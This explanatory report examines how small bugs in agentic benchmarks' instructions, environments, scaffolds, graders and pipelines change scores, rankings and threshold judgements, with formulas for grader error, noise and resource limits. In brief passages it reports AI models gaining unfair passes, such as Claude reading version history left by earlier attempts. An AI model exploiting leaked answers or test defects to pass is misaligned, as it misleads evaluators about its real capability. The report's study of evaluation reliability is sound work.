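# When small bugs in agentic benchmarks change conclusions about AI capability

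## What a small evaluation bug is and which conclusions it can change

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI model acts over many steps in a working environment, such as a computer terminal or a simulated airline booking desk, before a grader marks the outcome. Older benchmarks mostly ask a model a question and compare its answer with a key. An agentic benchmark needs a small computer system for each task, software that connects the model to that system, and tests that accept a correct result in any form. All of this is code, and it contains errors. Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired 19 tasks and removed eight in version 4.0 of the benchmark, a widely used set of command-line tasks, and described benchmarks in general as "complex simulations that contain bugs and need to be maintained".

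Most such errors look minor, and whether they are depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Customers use a score to pick a model, while researchers use the same score to track progress and developers use it to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

### From instruction to score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and one of them requires the model to write a program that reads a web server's record of every login attempt and lists the ten network addresses with the most failed logins.

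The model first receives an instruction that describes the job. If the instruction doesn't name the output file but the grader opens only top10.txt, a model that saves a perfect list as results.txt fails. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this same fault from an audit of Terminal-Bench.

The agent works in an environment made up of the container (an isolated copy of an operating system), files, network, tools and any simulated users that belong to the task. An environment can provide too few resources, as when the container runs out of memory while loading the login record. It can also expose information the agent should not have. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

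The scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the software between the model and its environment. It gives the model its tools and runs its loop of calls, passing each command to the container and returning the output until the model stops or hits a limit. If the scaffold silently cuts output after a thousand lines, the model may count failed logins in only a fraction of the record without detecting that the rest is missing.

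The grader is the set of tests, rules or judge model that then marks the attempt as passed or failed. A grader can fail a correct attempt or pass a bad one. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Anthropic found a grader that penalised the answer 96.12 because the stored answer was 96.124991… On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, some airline requests are impossible on purpose, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned nothing passed those tasks. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

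The last two stages, recording and averaging, get less attention because they don't look like tests. The evaluation pipeline (the code that starts tasks, runs the grader, logs what happened and computes scores) first records each attempt. At this stage, a crashed container can be logged as an ordinary failure, or a second attempt can overwrite the first. The pipeline then averages the results. On Terminal-Bench, the score is the percentage of tasks solved, generally averaged over several runs of the whole set, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and five others crash. If the pipeline drops the five crashes from the total, the score rises from 60% to 63.2% (60 out of 95), even though the model did nothing differently.

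Zhu and colleagues reduce the requirements to two. Task validity means that a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the evaluation returns a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. They checked ten popular agentic benchmarks and found seven with flaws in task validity and seven with flaws in outcome validity, so readers can't simply assume that a benchmark meets either requirement.

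### Bugs, noise, design choices and leaked answers

In this report, a bug is a fault in the instruction, environment, scaffold, grader or pipeline that makes the recorded result differ from the one the evaluation's designers meant to record. Scores also change for reasons other than bugs, which need different remedies.

One of these is chance. The same model on the same task may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday, because it picks its words partly at random and an early difference sends the whole attempt down another path. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports an experiment with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, using three models and two scaffolds. A score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. Setting the models' randomness control to zero did not remove the variation. More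 runs average chance away. They do nothing for a grader that rejects correct answers, which will reject them a thousand times over. (Some bugs do strike at random, such as a brief memory spike that kills a container. More runs then give a steadier estimate of a score that is still too low.)

Design choices can be harder to tell from bugs, and people argue about them. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, scored by how few moves the model needs compared with human players. Its official scaffold discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the old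 history instead. OpenAI attributed much of the model's earlier confusion to the scaffold's settings. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

Discarding the reasoning was a design choice, because the scaffold did what its designers intended and they were ready to defend it. That is a fair rough test. If the scaffold had been meant to keep the reasoning and lost it, that would have been a bug. ARC Prize has since tested a later model with two scaffolds. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled. The first compares models through one minimal interface, and the second measures what a model can do with the tools its developer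 built for it. A reader who mistakes one score for the other will reach a badly wrong conclusion even if there is no bug.

A memory limit can be a legitimate test condition or a source of bugs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* points out that a tight limit rewards lean programs and a generous one rewards heavy tools, and that both are legitimate things to test. But when a momentary spike in memory use kills the container, the failure is a bug.

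Training on the test's answers, usually called contamination, can affect results even when every part of the pipeline works. The model produces a correct solution and the grader rightly accepts it, but the solution came from memory. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists contamination as one reason the company stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified. Fixing the code doesn't help, so the maintainers have to replace the tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because their solutions were public.

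### The basic terms

The invented login task and two invented models, A and B, are enough to fix the vocabulary.

- A false failure is an attempt that deserved to pass, or would have passed without the bug, but that the pipeline records as failed. Example: model A lists the right ten addresses, and the grader rejects the file over a blank last line.
- A false pass is an attempt that did not show the tested ability but that the pipeline records as passed. Example: model B copies the list from a file that an earlier attempt left in the container.
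- An even error hits all compared models at the same rate. Example: a dead download link costs A and B four tasks each.
- An uneven error hits some models more than others. Example: the blank-line rule costs A four tasks, because A habitually ends files that way, and costs B none.
- The margin is the distance between a result and the point at which the conclusion drawn from it would change. Example: A scores 60% and B 62%, so "B is better" has a margin of two points.
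- A material bug is one whose correction would change the stated conclusion or the decision that rests on it. Example: without the blank-line rule A scores 64%, and "B is better" is false.

Errors in a benchmark can affect models unevenly because models have different habits. The research group METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. In several of its tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required models to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instruction, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a second case, from Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. A newer model had picked up the habit of limiting the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened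 to avoid a defect in the test software and made it look better than the older model. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

### Small in which sense?

People call a bug small for at least three reasons: the faulty code is short, the bug affects few tasks, or fixing it barely changes the score. Neither of the first two guarantees the third.

METR's error was to confuse "at least" with "more than", a difference of one character in most programming languages. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, which was not a bug on the reading above but also shows how much a short change to code can affect a score. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found rigid number matching, some ambiguous instructions and some tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and the score rose to 95% after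 fixes. The fixes account for only part of that 53-point gain, because the second run also used a less restrictive scaffold, and the two totals alone are not enough to separate the causes.

A bug can also affect many tasks without changing the score. If it breaks 20 tasks out of 100 but every model would have failed those 20 anyway, all scores stay the same. Ten false failures and ten false passes also cancel out, which leaves the score correct but 20 of the 100 results wrong. These errors don't matter to someone who only wants the average, but they mislead someone who wants to know which tasks the model can do.

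A bug's size can be measured by how much code it involves, how many tasks it affects, or how many points it changes a score by. Whether it changes a conclusion depends on how the change in score compares with the margin behind that conclusion.

### Five kinds of conclusion

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, separate three reasons for running an evaluation: checking that a change to a model hasn't broken anything, ranking models for people choosing one, and finding out where the field stands. They blame much of the confusion about benchmarks on treating these reasons as interchangeable. When judging bugs, it helps to sort evaluations by the claim someone makes from the results, which gives five kinds.

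1. An absolute score: "the model solves 60% of these tasks". Any error that does not cancel out makes the number wrong, though "roughly 60%" survives more than "60.4%" does.
2. A difference between two models: "A is better than B", or "A is better by five points". Uneven errors are the main danger here.
3. A ranking of many models. This is a bundle of pairwise differences, and the closest pair is the first to give way.
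4. A trend: "scores have doubled since spring". A bug that stays in place throughout may shift every point on the curve alike. One that somebody repairs halfway through can produce a jump that no model earned.
5. A position relative to a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or other action. Developers often use a low score as a rule-out, meaning evidence that a model is still below the threshold, and false failures push a score in just that direction.

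One bug can invalidate some of these conclusions without affecting others. The dead link that makes A and B each fail four tasks lowers both absolute scores by four points but doesn't change the difference between them.

### How large the differences are

Adjacent entries on a leaderboard often have very similar scores, so a small bug can change their order. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard reproduced by the data company Snorkel AI, the entries ranked 14 to 17 score 66.1%, 65.8%, 65.8% and 65.6%. These scores are within half a point of each other, and each has an error bar of about plus or minus three points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any leaderboard gap below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. If a bug lowered only the 14th entry's score by three points, that entry would fall to 63.1%, the lowest of the four.

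Progress over time can be much larger than the effect of a small bug. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, though its audit also judged about 30% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken. Even if a bug inflated only the later score by three points, correcting it would reduce the rise from 57 points to 54.

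Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) notes that the best verified score on the benchmark's semi-private games was 0.51% at its launch in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, and also gives a score of 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A three-point error would not change the conclusion that models went from hardly playing these games to playing most of them well. It could, however, greatly change the ratio between the scores, because the first score is so close to zero. The rise from 0.51% to 70.3% is a 138-fold increase, but if a bug had hidden three points in March, the true increase would be about 20-fold.

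The gap between a model's score and a capability threshold has no typical size. If a developer treats 50% on some test as the warning line and a model scores 48%, the gap is two points, regardless of how much the field's scores rose that year.

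## Calculating how far a bug can move a score or a comparison

On a 100-task benchmark, a two-point margin is a difference of two tasks. The number of tasks a bug affects sets an upper limit on its effect, so that number is often enough to determine whether the bug matters without new runs. When the bug is in code that every task uses, this limit is too loose to help, and the calculation has to start from how often the grader makes errors and for which models.

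### The most a bug can do

If every task carries equal weight and a bug affects a share f of them, the bug can move the score by at most f. The score moves that far if the model deserved to pass every affected task and the pipeline failed it on all of them, or the reverse. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives the full pool of Terminal-Bench 2.0 as 89 tasks, so one bad task can shift a score by at most 1/89, or 1.1 percentage points. The limit is higher when only some of the tasks are scored. The paper's agent was developed on 36 of the 89 tasks, and on that subset one task was worth 2.8 points.

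The bound still holds if the maintainers delete the affected tasks instead of repairing them. The full score is a weighted average of the scores on the sound and affected tasks, with weights 1 − f and f. Deleting the affected tasks therefore moves the full score by f times the difference between those two scores, and that difference can't exceed 100 points. In the earlier example, dropping five crashed attempts out of 100 raised a score by 3.2 points, which is within the five-point bound.

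A bug that can only cause false failures lowers each model's score by between zero and f, so it can change the gap between two models by at most f. If the bug can also cause false passes, the gap can change by up to 2f, because a task that one model should pass and the other should fail can be scored the other way round. A bug in one task out of 89 can therefore move the gap by up to 1.1 points in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Both are larger than the half point that separated the 14th and 17th entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard.

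Saved results often tighten the bound without new runs. A bug that only causes false failures did not change the result of any task the model passed. If such a bug affects eight of 89 tasks and the model passed six of those eight, at most two results are wrong, and the largest possible error falls from 9.0 points to 2.2.

The bound is useless for faults in shared code. If a faulty grading rule applies to every task, f is 100% and the bound is 100 points, which is already the largest error a score can have.

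### How often the grader errs

Shared faults call for rates instead of task counts. Let p be the true success rate, meaning the share of attempts that deserve to pass. Let a be the false-failure rate, the share of those deserving attempts that the pipeline fails. Let b be the false-pass rate, the share of undeserving attempts that it passes. Recorded passes come from deserving attempts that survive grading, p(1 − a), and from undeserving attempts that slip through, (1 − p)b. Adding them gives:

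observed score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b)

With a true rate of 70%, a false-failure rate of 10% and a false-pass rate of 5%, the recorded score is 64.5%. False failures lower it by 7 points, and false passes raise it by 1.5.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this equation to language models that grade other models' answers. They also give its inverse, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

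true success rate = (observed score − b) / (1 − a − b)

Whether a grader overrates or underrates a model depends partly on how good the model is. Only correct attempts can be falsely failed, and strong models produce more of them. If a is the false-failure rate and b is the false-pass rate, the two errors cancel when the model's true score p equals b/(a + b). Lee and colleagues give the example of a poor judge with a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-failure rate of 10%, which overrates every model whose true score is below 75% and underrates every model above that.

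The same thing happens with far better graders. A grader that wrongly fails 5% of good attempts and wrongly passes 1% of bad ones gives a model with a true score of 20% a score of 19.8%. It gives a later model with a true score of 90% a score of 85.6%. The error has grown from 0.2 points to 4.4 even though the grader's code hasn't changed, so a check that found the grader accurate enough two years ago doesn't show that it is accurate enough now.

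Auditing only failed attempts can lead to a wrong estimate of a, because it measures the share of failures that were false, while a is the share of successful attempts graded as failures. If 100 attempts have a true success rate of 70%, a false-failure rate of 10% and no false passes, the grader records 63 passes and 37 failures, seven of them false. The auditor finds that 19% of failures were wrong. Using 0.19 as a in the inverse formula would give a corrected score of 77.8%, almost eight points too high.

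### Even and uneven errors in numbers

When two models face the same a and the same b, subtracting one observed score from the other makes the lone b disappear:

observed gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

At the rates used above (10% and 5%), a true lead of ten points shows up as 8.5. The lead shrinks, but it can't change sign while a + b is below 1. (Above 1, the grader is worse than a coin toss and tends to rank models backwards.)

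Medical statisticians have dealt with this for decades as non-differential misclassification. In a trial that records whether each patient responded to treatment, recording errors pull the measured treatment effect toward zero if they are equally likely in every group and independent of other errors, according to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*. A bug that affects two models at the same rate therefore makes a real difference between them easier to miss, and it makes any claim about the size of a lead unreliable.

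Errors that affect models unevenly are worse, because they can make one of two equally able models appear to lead. Suppose models A and B both have a true success rate of 70%, and the grader never passes a failed attempt but wrongly fails 10% of A's successful attempts and 2% of B's. A scores 63% and B scores 68.6%, a gap of 5.6 points. A would need a true success rate of 76.2% to match B's score, so a real lead of about six points would look like a tie.

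The calculation can also start from published scores, which is more useful to someone who has just heard about a bug. In the earlier example, A scored 60% and B scored 62%. Assume there are no false passes and the bug never hurts B. A's corrected score then equals B's if A's false-failure rate is 1 − 60/62, or 3.2%. A single quirk in how A uses blank lines could cause that many failures. If A had scored 40%, the rate would have to be 35%, and someone would probably have noticed a grader rejecting a third of one model's correct solutions.

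One bug can affect two models at different rates, partly because they have different habits, but also because they solve different tasks. Suppose a missing library makes four of 89 tasks impossible for every model. If model A would have solved all four and model B only one, A loses 4.5 points and B loses 1.1. Such differences may average out over hundreds of affected tasks if the models are of similar strength, but can easily remain when there are only four. Showing that a bug affected models equally therefore requires looking at the affected tasks, even if every model ran the same code.

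An agent's behavior also affects some graders. In an interactive benchmark, the grader runs when the episode ends, and *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that the episode ends when the agent or the simulated user takes a specific action, such as calling a particular tool.

Judge models often have error rates that differ between agents, so this should be the working assumption. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports tests of 15 automatic judges on AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent attempts that experts had also labelled. When agents were compared within the same tasks, nine of the 15 judges showed uneven error at the 5% significance level, and five still did after correction for the number of tests. The judges were most likely to pass a failed attempt when it came from the strongest agent. They were also more likely to pass one when other agents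 had solved the task, and weak agents have more failures of that kind. The first pattern favours strong agents and the second favours weak ones, so nobody can safely guess which agents the total error favours.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how far a judge's errors can move a comparison. The test used MMLU-Pro, a question-and-answer benchmark, but the same formula applies to agentic benchmarks. On the biology questions, the small model Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. On mathematics, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, but the judges put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in all four cases, so a reader who checked only for statistical significance would have accepted all four results.

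Fiedler estimated the error rates on one model's answers and used them to correct both models' scores. This made things worse, increasing the biology deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The inverse formula divides by 1 − a − b, which for Gemma 3's biology answers was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, meaning that the judges could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any mismatch between the two models' error rates. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals more than 90 points wide. The formula is therefore much more reliable for estimating how far a grader's errors could have moved a score than for correcting the score, at least when the grader is poor.

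### Setting a bug beside random error

A bug shifts a score that already varies by chance, and on a small benchmark that variation is large. The usual measure of it is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a large imagined pool of similar tasks. With one pass-or-fail attempt at each of n tasks and an observed score s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 70% on 89 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the 95% interval extends about 9.5 points either way. A bug that changes the result of one task moves the score by only 1.1 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation of that size.

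Five attempts per task do not divide the standard error by √5. Part of the luck lies in which tasks ended up in the benchmark, part in how each attempt turned out, and repeated attempts shrink only the second part. Miller gives an example in which the tasks' success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The choice of tasks then contributes a variance of 1/12 per task and the attempts contribute 1/6, divided by the number of attempts. For 89 tasks this gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

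| Attempts per task | For similar new tasks | For these 89 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 3.1 | 0 |

Treating five attempts at 89 tasks as 445 independent results is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of 2.4 points, which is wrong for both columns. Miller warns against this because attempts at the same task are not independent.

Which column to use depends on the claim. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" across the wider population of similar ones. Two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second. Whether a bug changed the order of a leaderboard is a question about the fixed set, whereas whether model A is better than model B at command-line work is a question about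 the wider population. For the wider population, the standard error in the example above would still be 3.1 points with unlimited attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper on this point because its confidence intervals cover only the variation between runs.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures how much scores vary by chance when the set of tasks is fixed. It tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and randomness setting, with ten runs of each on the same 500 tasks. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The coding model DeepSWE-preview in a minimal scaffold averaged 31.4%, with single runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%.

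The paper uses this spread to calculate how many runs a reliable comparison needs. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two models. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² runs. At the median spread, each model needs two runs to detect a five-point difference, nine for two points and 36 for one point. Smaller benchmarks need more. If the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks varied as much as those 500 did, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 points, and detecting a two-point difference would take about 50 runs of each model. Few evaluators will pay for that many runs, which is one reason to do the calculation on paper first.

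### Why paired comparison is sharper

Comparing two models task by task gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them from the same runs. Suppose A passes 60 of 89 tasks and B passes 55, a lead of 5.6 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is 7.2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But both models attempted the same tasks. Suppose they get the same result on 80 of them, A alone passes seven, and B alone passes two. Only those nine tasks provide evidence about which model is better, and the standard error of the task-by-task differences is just 3.3 points. The lead is still less than two standard errors, but luck is now a less likely explanation.

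Pairing helps because a benchmark that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared part. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it needs no extra runs. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, an older coding benchmark with 164 problems. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, two models need to differ by about 11 points before the difference is significant. Pairing lowers that to eight, and also making many attempts per problem lowers it to between two and four.

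Wang also offers a shortcut for people who have only the published scores. On most benchmarks, with one attempt per task, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For 89 tasks and scores near 70%, that is about five points. This figure is rough, and the normal approximation behind such calculations is somewhat unreliable on fewer than 100 tasks.

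None of this removes the effect of a bug, and more runs can make it more misleading. Take the two equal models that scored 63% and 68.6% because of an uneven grader. After one run each on a small benchmark, a careful reader would not make much of the gap. After ten runs each, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the standard error of the gap is 0.67 points, and the false lead is more than eight standard errors from zero. Pairing doesn't help either, because it cancels only what the two models share, and an uneven error affects them differently.

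A bug much smaller than the noise can be harmless when the goal is only to estimate roughly how good a model is. With five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, a 1.1-point bias raises the typical error in an estimate of the model's score on similar new tasks from 3.6 points to about 3.8.

### Why broken tasks matter more near the top

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score it allows once its broken tasks are taken into account. If nobody can legitimately pass a share f of the tasks, the ceiling is 1 − f, and a model that solves a share p of the sound tasks scores p(1 − f). The number of broken tasks stays put while models improve, so these tasks make up a growing part of what is left:

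share of recorded failures that come from broken tasks = f / (1 − observed score)

If bugs make 5% of a benchmark's tasks impossible to pass, those tasks account for one in eight failures by a model that scores 60%, and the benchmark still mostly measures ability. The same tasks account for half the failures of a model that scores 90%, and five in six for a model that scores 94%.

Impossible tasks also distort comparisons between models. Suppose five of every 100 tasks are impossible, and one model scores 90% and its successor 93%. On the sound tasks, failures fell from five to two, a cut of 60%. Across all 100 tasks, they fell from ten to seven, a cut of 30%, so the impossible tasks make the percentage reduction look half as large. If a model scored 97% on the same benchmark, some of its passes would have to be false, because only 95% of the tasks can be solved.

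On a clean benchmark, by contrast, the strongest systems can solve nearly every task, which leaves little room to rank them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a repaired edition of the coding benchmark, reports that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of correctly graded tasks, and concludes that small differences among them are not differences in capability. The benchmark is still useful for comparing smaller and cheaper systems, which range from 87.2% to 97.5%. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports statistical ties between neighbouring agents on two other leaderboards and relates them to grader error.

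Saved results give an upper limit for f in the formula. Barring false passes, every model will have failed the tasks that nobody can pass, so f can be no larger than the share of tasks that every model failed. It is harder to tell how many of those tasks are broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) argues that an all-fail result becomes useful only once its cause is known. Its checks include whether the reference solution passes, whether an empty solution fails, whether the agent can reach the tools it needs, and whether the failed attempts got as far as the part that was supposed to be hard.

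Even a modest error rate can distort the best models' scores. *MMGist* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that combine images and text, cites a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues that found wrong answer labels for an average of 3.3% of items across ten major benchmarks, enough to change model rankings. If 3.3% of an agentic benchmark's tasks were impossible and the best model scored 95%, about two-thirds of its failures would be on impossible tasks.

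### Sorting bugs before rerunning anything

In the earlier example, A scores 60% and B scores 62% on 100 tasks, and the claim is that B is better. A bug that causes a false failure on one task can change the gap by at most one point, so B stays ahead. A bug that affects four tasks could overturn the claim, but only if it wrongly failed A on more of them than B. If the saved results show that A passed all four, correcting the bug could only widen B's lead.

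The table generalizes this reasoning. "Even" means that someone has checked the affected attempts and found similar error rates for the models compared, with a + b below 1.

| Affected share | Direction | Evenness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| f is smaller than the margin (for a gap, 2f if the bug causes both kinds of error) | Any | Any | Cannot matter |
| f is larger, or unknown | A correction could only strengthen the conclusion | Any | Cannot matter |
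| f is larger, or unknown | A correction could weaken the conclusion | Even | Might matter: the order of the models is safe, but the scores and the size of the lead may be wrong, so try plausible values of a and b |
| f is larger, or unknown | A correction could weaken the conclusion, or the direction is unknown | Uneven or unchecked | Must be measured |

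## Judging environment faults: memory limits, timeouts and crashed runs

Faults in memory and time limits usually belong in the bottom row of that table. A limit applies to every task, and agents differ widely in how much memory and time they use. The effect has to be measured by changing the limit, running the same model again and comparing the results.

### How a brief spike kills a container

Anthropic runs its test containers on Kubernetes, which lets an evaluator control each container's memory through two settings. The official guide, *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, calls them the request and the limit. The request is the amount of memory the machine reserves for the container. The container can use more than this, up to the limit, if the machine has memory free. If it exceeds the limit, the operating system may kill a process inside it.

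Suppose a task's specification lists 2 GB of memory, and the evaluator uses that number for both the container's request (the memory reserved for it) and its limit (the most it may use). The container then can't use any memory beyond its request, and a program that needs 2.1 GB for one second can end the run. An evaluator can make the two settings equal by accident, because Kubernetes normally copies the limit into the request when someone sets only the limit.

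Coding agents are especially prone to such spikes. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled the memory use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, every second across 144 software repair runs with two models. The scaffold used a steady 185 MB or so, but test suites and package installations pushed memory far above that, usually for a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB. Some agents also ran the same tests repeatedly without releasing memory, so a limit that was adequate for the first attempt could kill a later one.

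The 95th-percentile memory spike during test runs was 518 MB with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 234 MB with GLM-4.7-Flash. A container with 300 MB to spare would therefore kill some of Haiku's test runs but few of GLM's.

### Anthropic's experiment with six resource settings

Anthropic found the problem when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores failed to match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Both setups followed the same published specification, but Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container the task's recommended resources and killed it if it exceeded them, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

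In an experiment published in February 2026, Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
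| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the resources lowered the error rate by 3.7 percentage points. The score would have risen by the same amount if every attempt that had crashed would otherwise have succeeded, but Anthropic found that most would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit while pursuing an approach that would not have worked. The crashes themselves can lower a score by at most the error rate, and they often lower it by much less.

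A p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the crashes had no effect on the score, though. The score rose 6 points overall, almost 4 of them above the threefold setting, which leaves about 2 below it. If that 2-point gain is real, roughly half of the crashes avoided below the threefold setting had prevented a success. Chance could easily have produced the gain, and Anthropic's reading of the attempts suggests a smaller effect, but someone defending a two-point lead still can't rule the effect out.

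Above the threefold setting, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic's explanation is that generous memory let the agent try approaches the limit had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. The error count may also have missed some processes killed for lack of memory, because the operating system typically stops one process rather than the whole container. An agent might then see a failed command and carry on with a worse plan.

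Whatever the mix, a looser limit was by then changing the test as well as repairing it. The number of crashes doesn't bound the effect of that change, because it also affects attempts that never crashed.

The task bn-fit-modify, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), shows how a memory limit set in a configuration file can favour one AI model over another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in library and stay within the same limit.

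Anthropic also varied the memory on SWE-bench, using 227 problems with 10 attempts at each. Scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, which is consistent with those tasks needing fewer resources. The effect on Terminal-Bench had the same direction across several Anthropic models, but its size varied. Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously.

It recommends specifying the guarantee and the kill limit separately for each task. The gap between them should be large enough to absorb spikes but small enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit at three times the specification met that standard. However, an evaluator who makes few runs will have so much noise that almost any gap passes. The rule works better with a stated tolerance, say one point, and enough runs to detect a difference of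 that size.

Terminal-Bench used this method to set the resources for version 4.0, and its maintainers now require new runs whenever an agent's resources change.

Published resource limits aren't always enforced. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle a changing stream of work, tells each agent that its container has 8 GB of memory. The container's settings list the same limit, but nothing enforced it, and measured use sometimes exceeded it. An agent that believed the instruction and restricted its memory use would have worked under a tighter limit than one that ignored it.

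### Time limits

Time limits can change scores much more than memory limits can. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Claude Code.

They also measured how much of the score difference between two scaffolds was due to speed. Codex is OpenAI's own scaffold, and Terminus-2 is a plain one that Terminal-Bench provides as a common baseline. With the standard time limits, moving GPT-5.4 from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered its score by about 20 points, and moving the smaller GPT-5.4 mini lowered its score by about 30. A workshop abstract by Buchanan, Linderman and Re gives the largest drop as 29.9 points. When the researchers extended the time limits to 32 times their original length, the gap for GPT-5.4 closed and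 the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points.

The longer runs show that Terminus-2 mostly makes GPT-5.4 mini slower, though the first result alone might suggest that it makes the model much less capable. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and a customer who needs repairs done within ten minutes may care more about the first result.

A time limit is normally a design choice, but it becomes a source of error when delays unrelated to the agent use up its time. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured the effect. A developer can reserve machines for its own tests, but an outside evaluator usually has to accept whatever speed the provider offers at that hour.

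Changing the limits for one competitor makes a comparison unfair, but it may not change the conclusion. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the top score after setting a flat limit of 30 minutes per task. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, so its agent got more time on 75 tasks and less on three. The maintainers removed the entry, but the agent still ranked first when OpenBlock Labs reran it with the proper limits.

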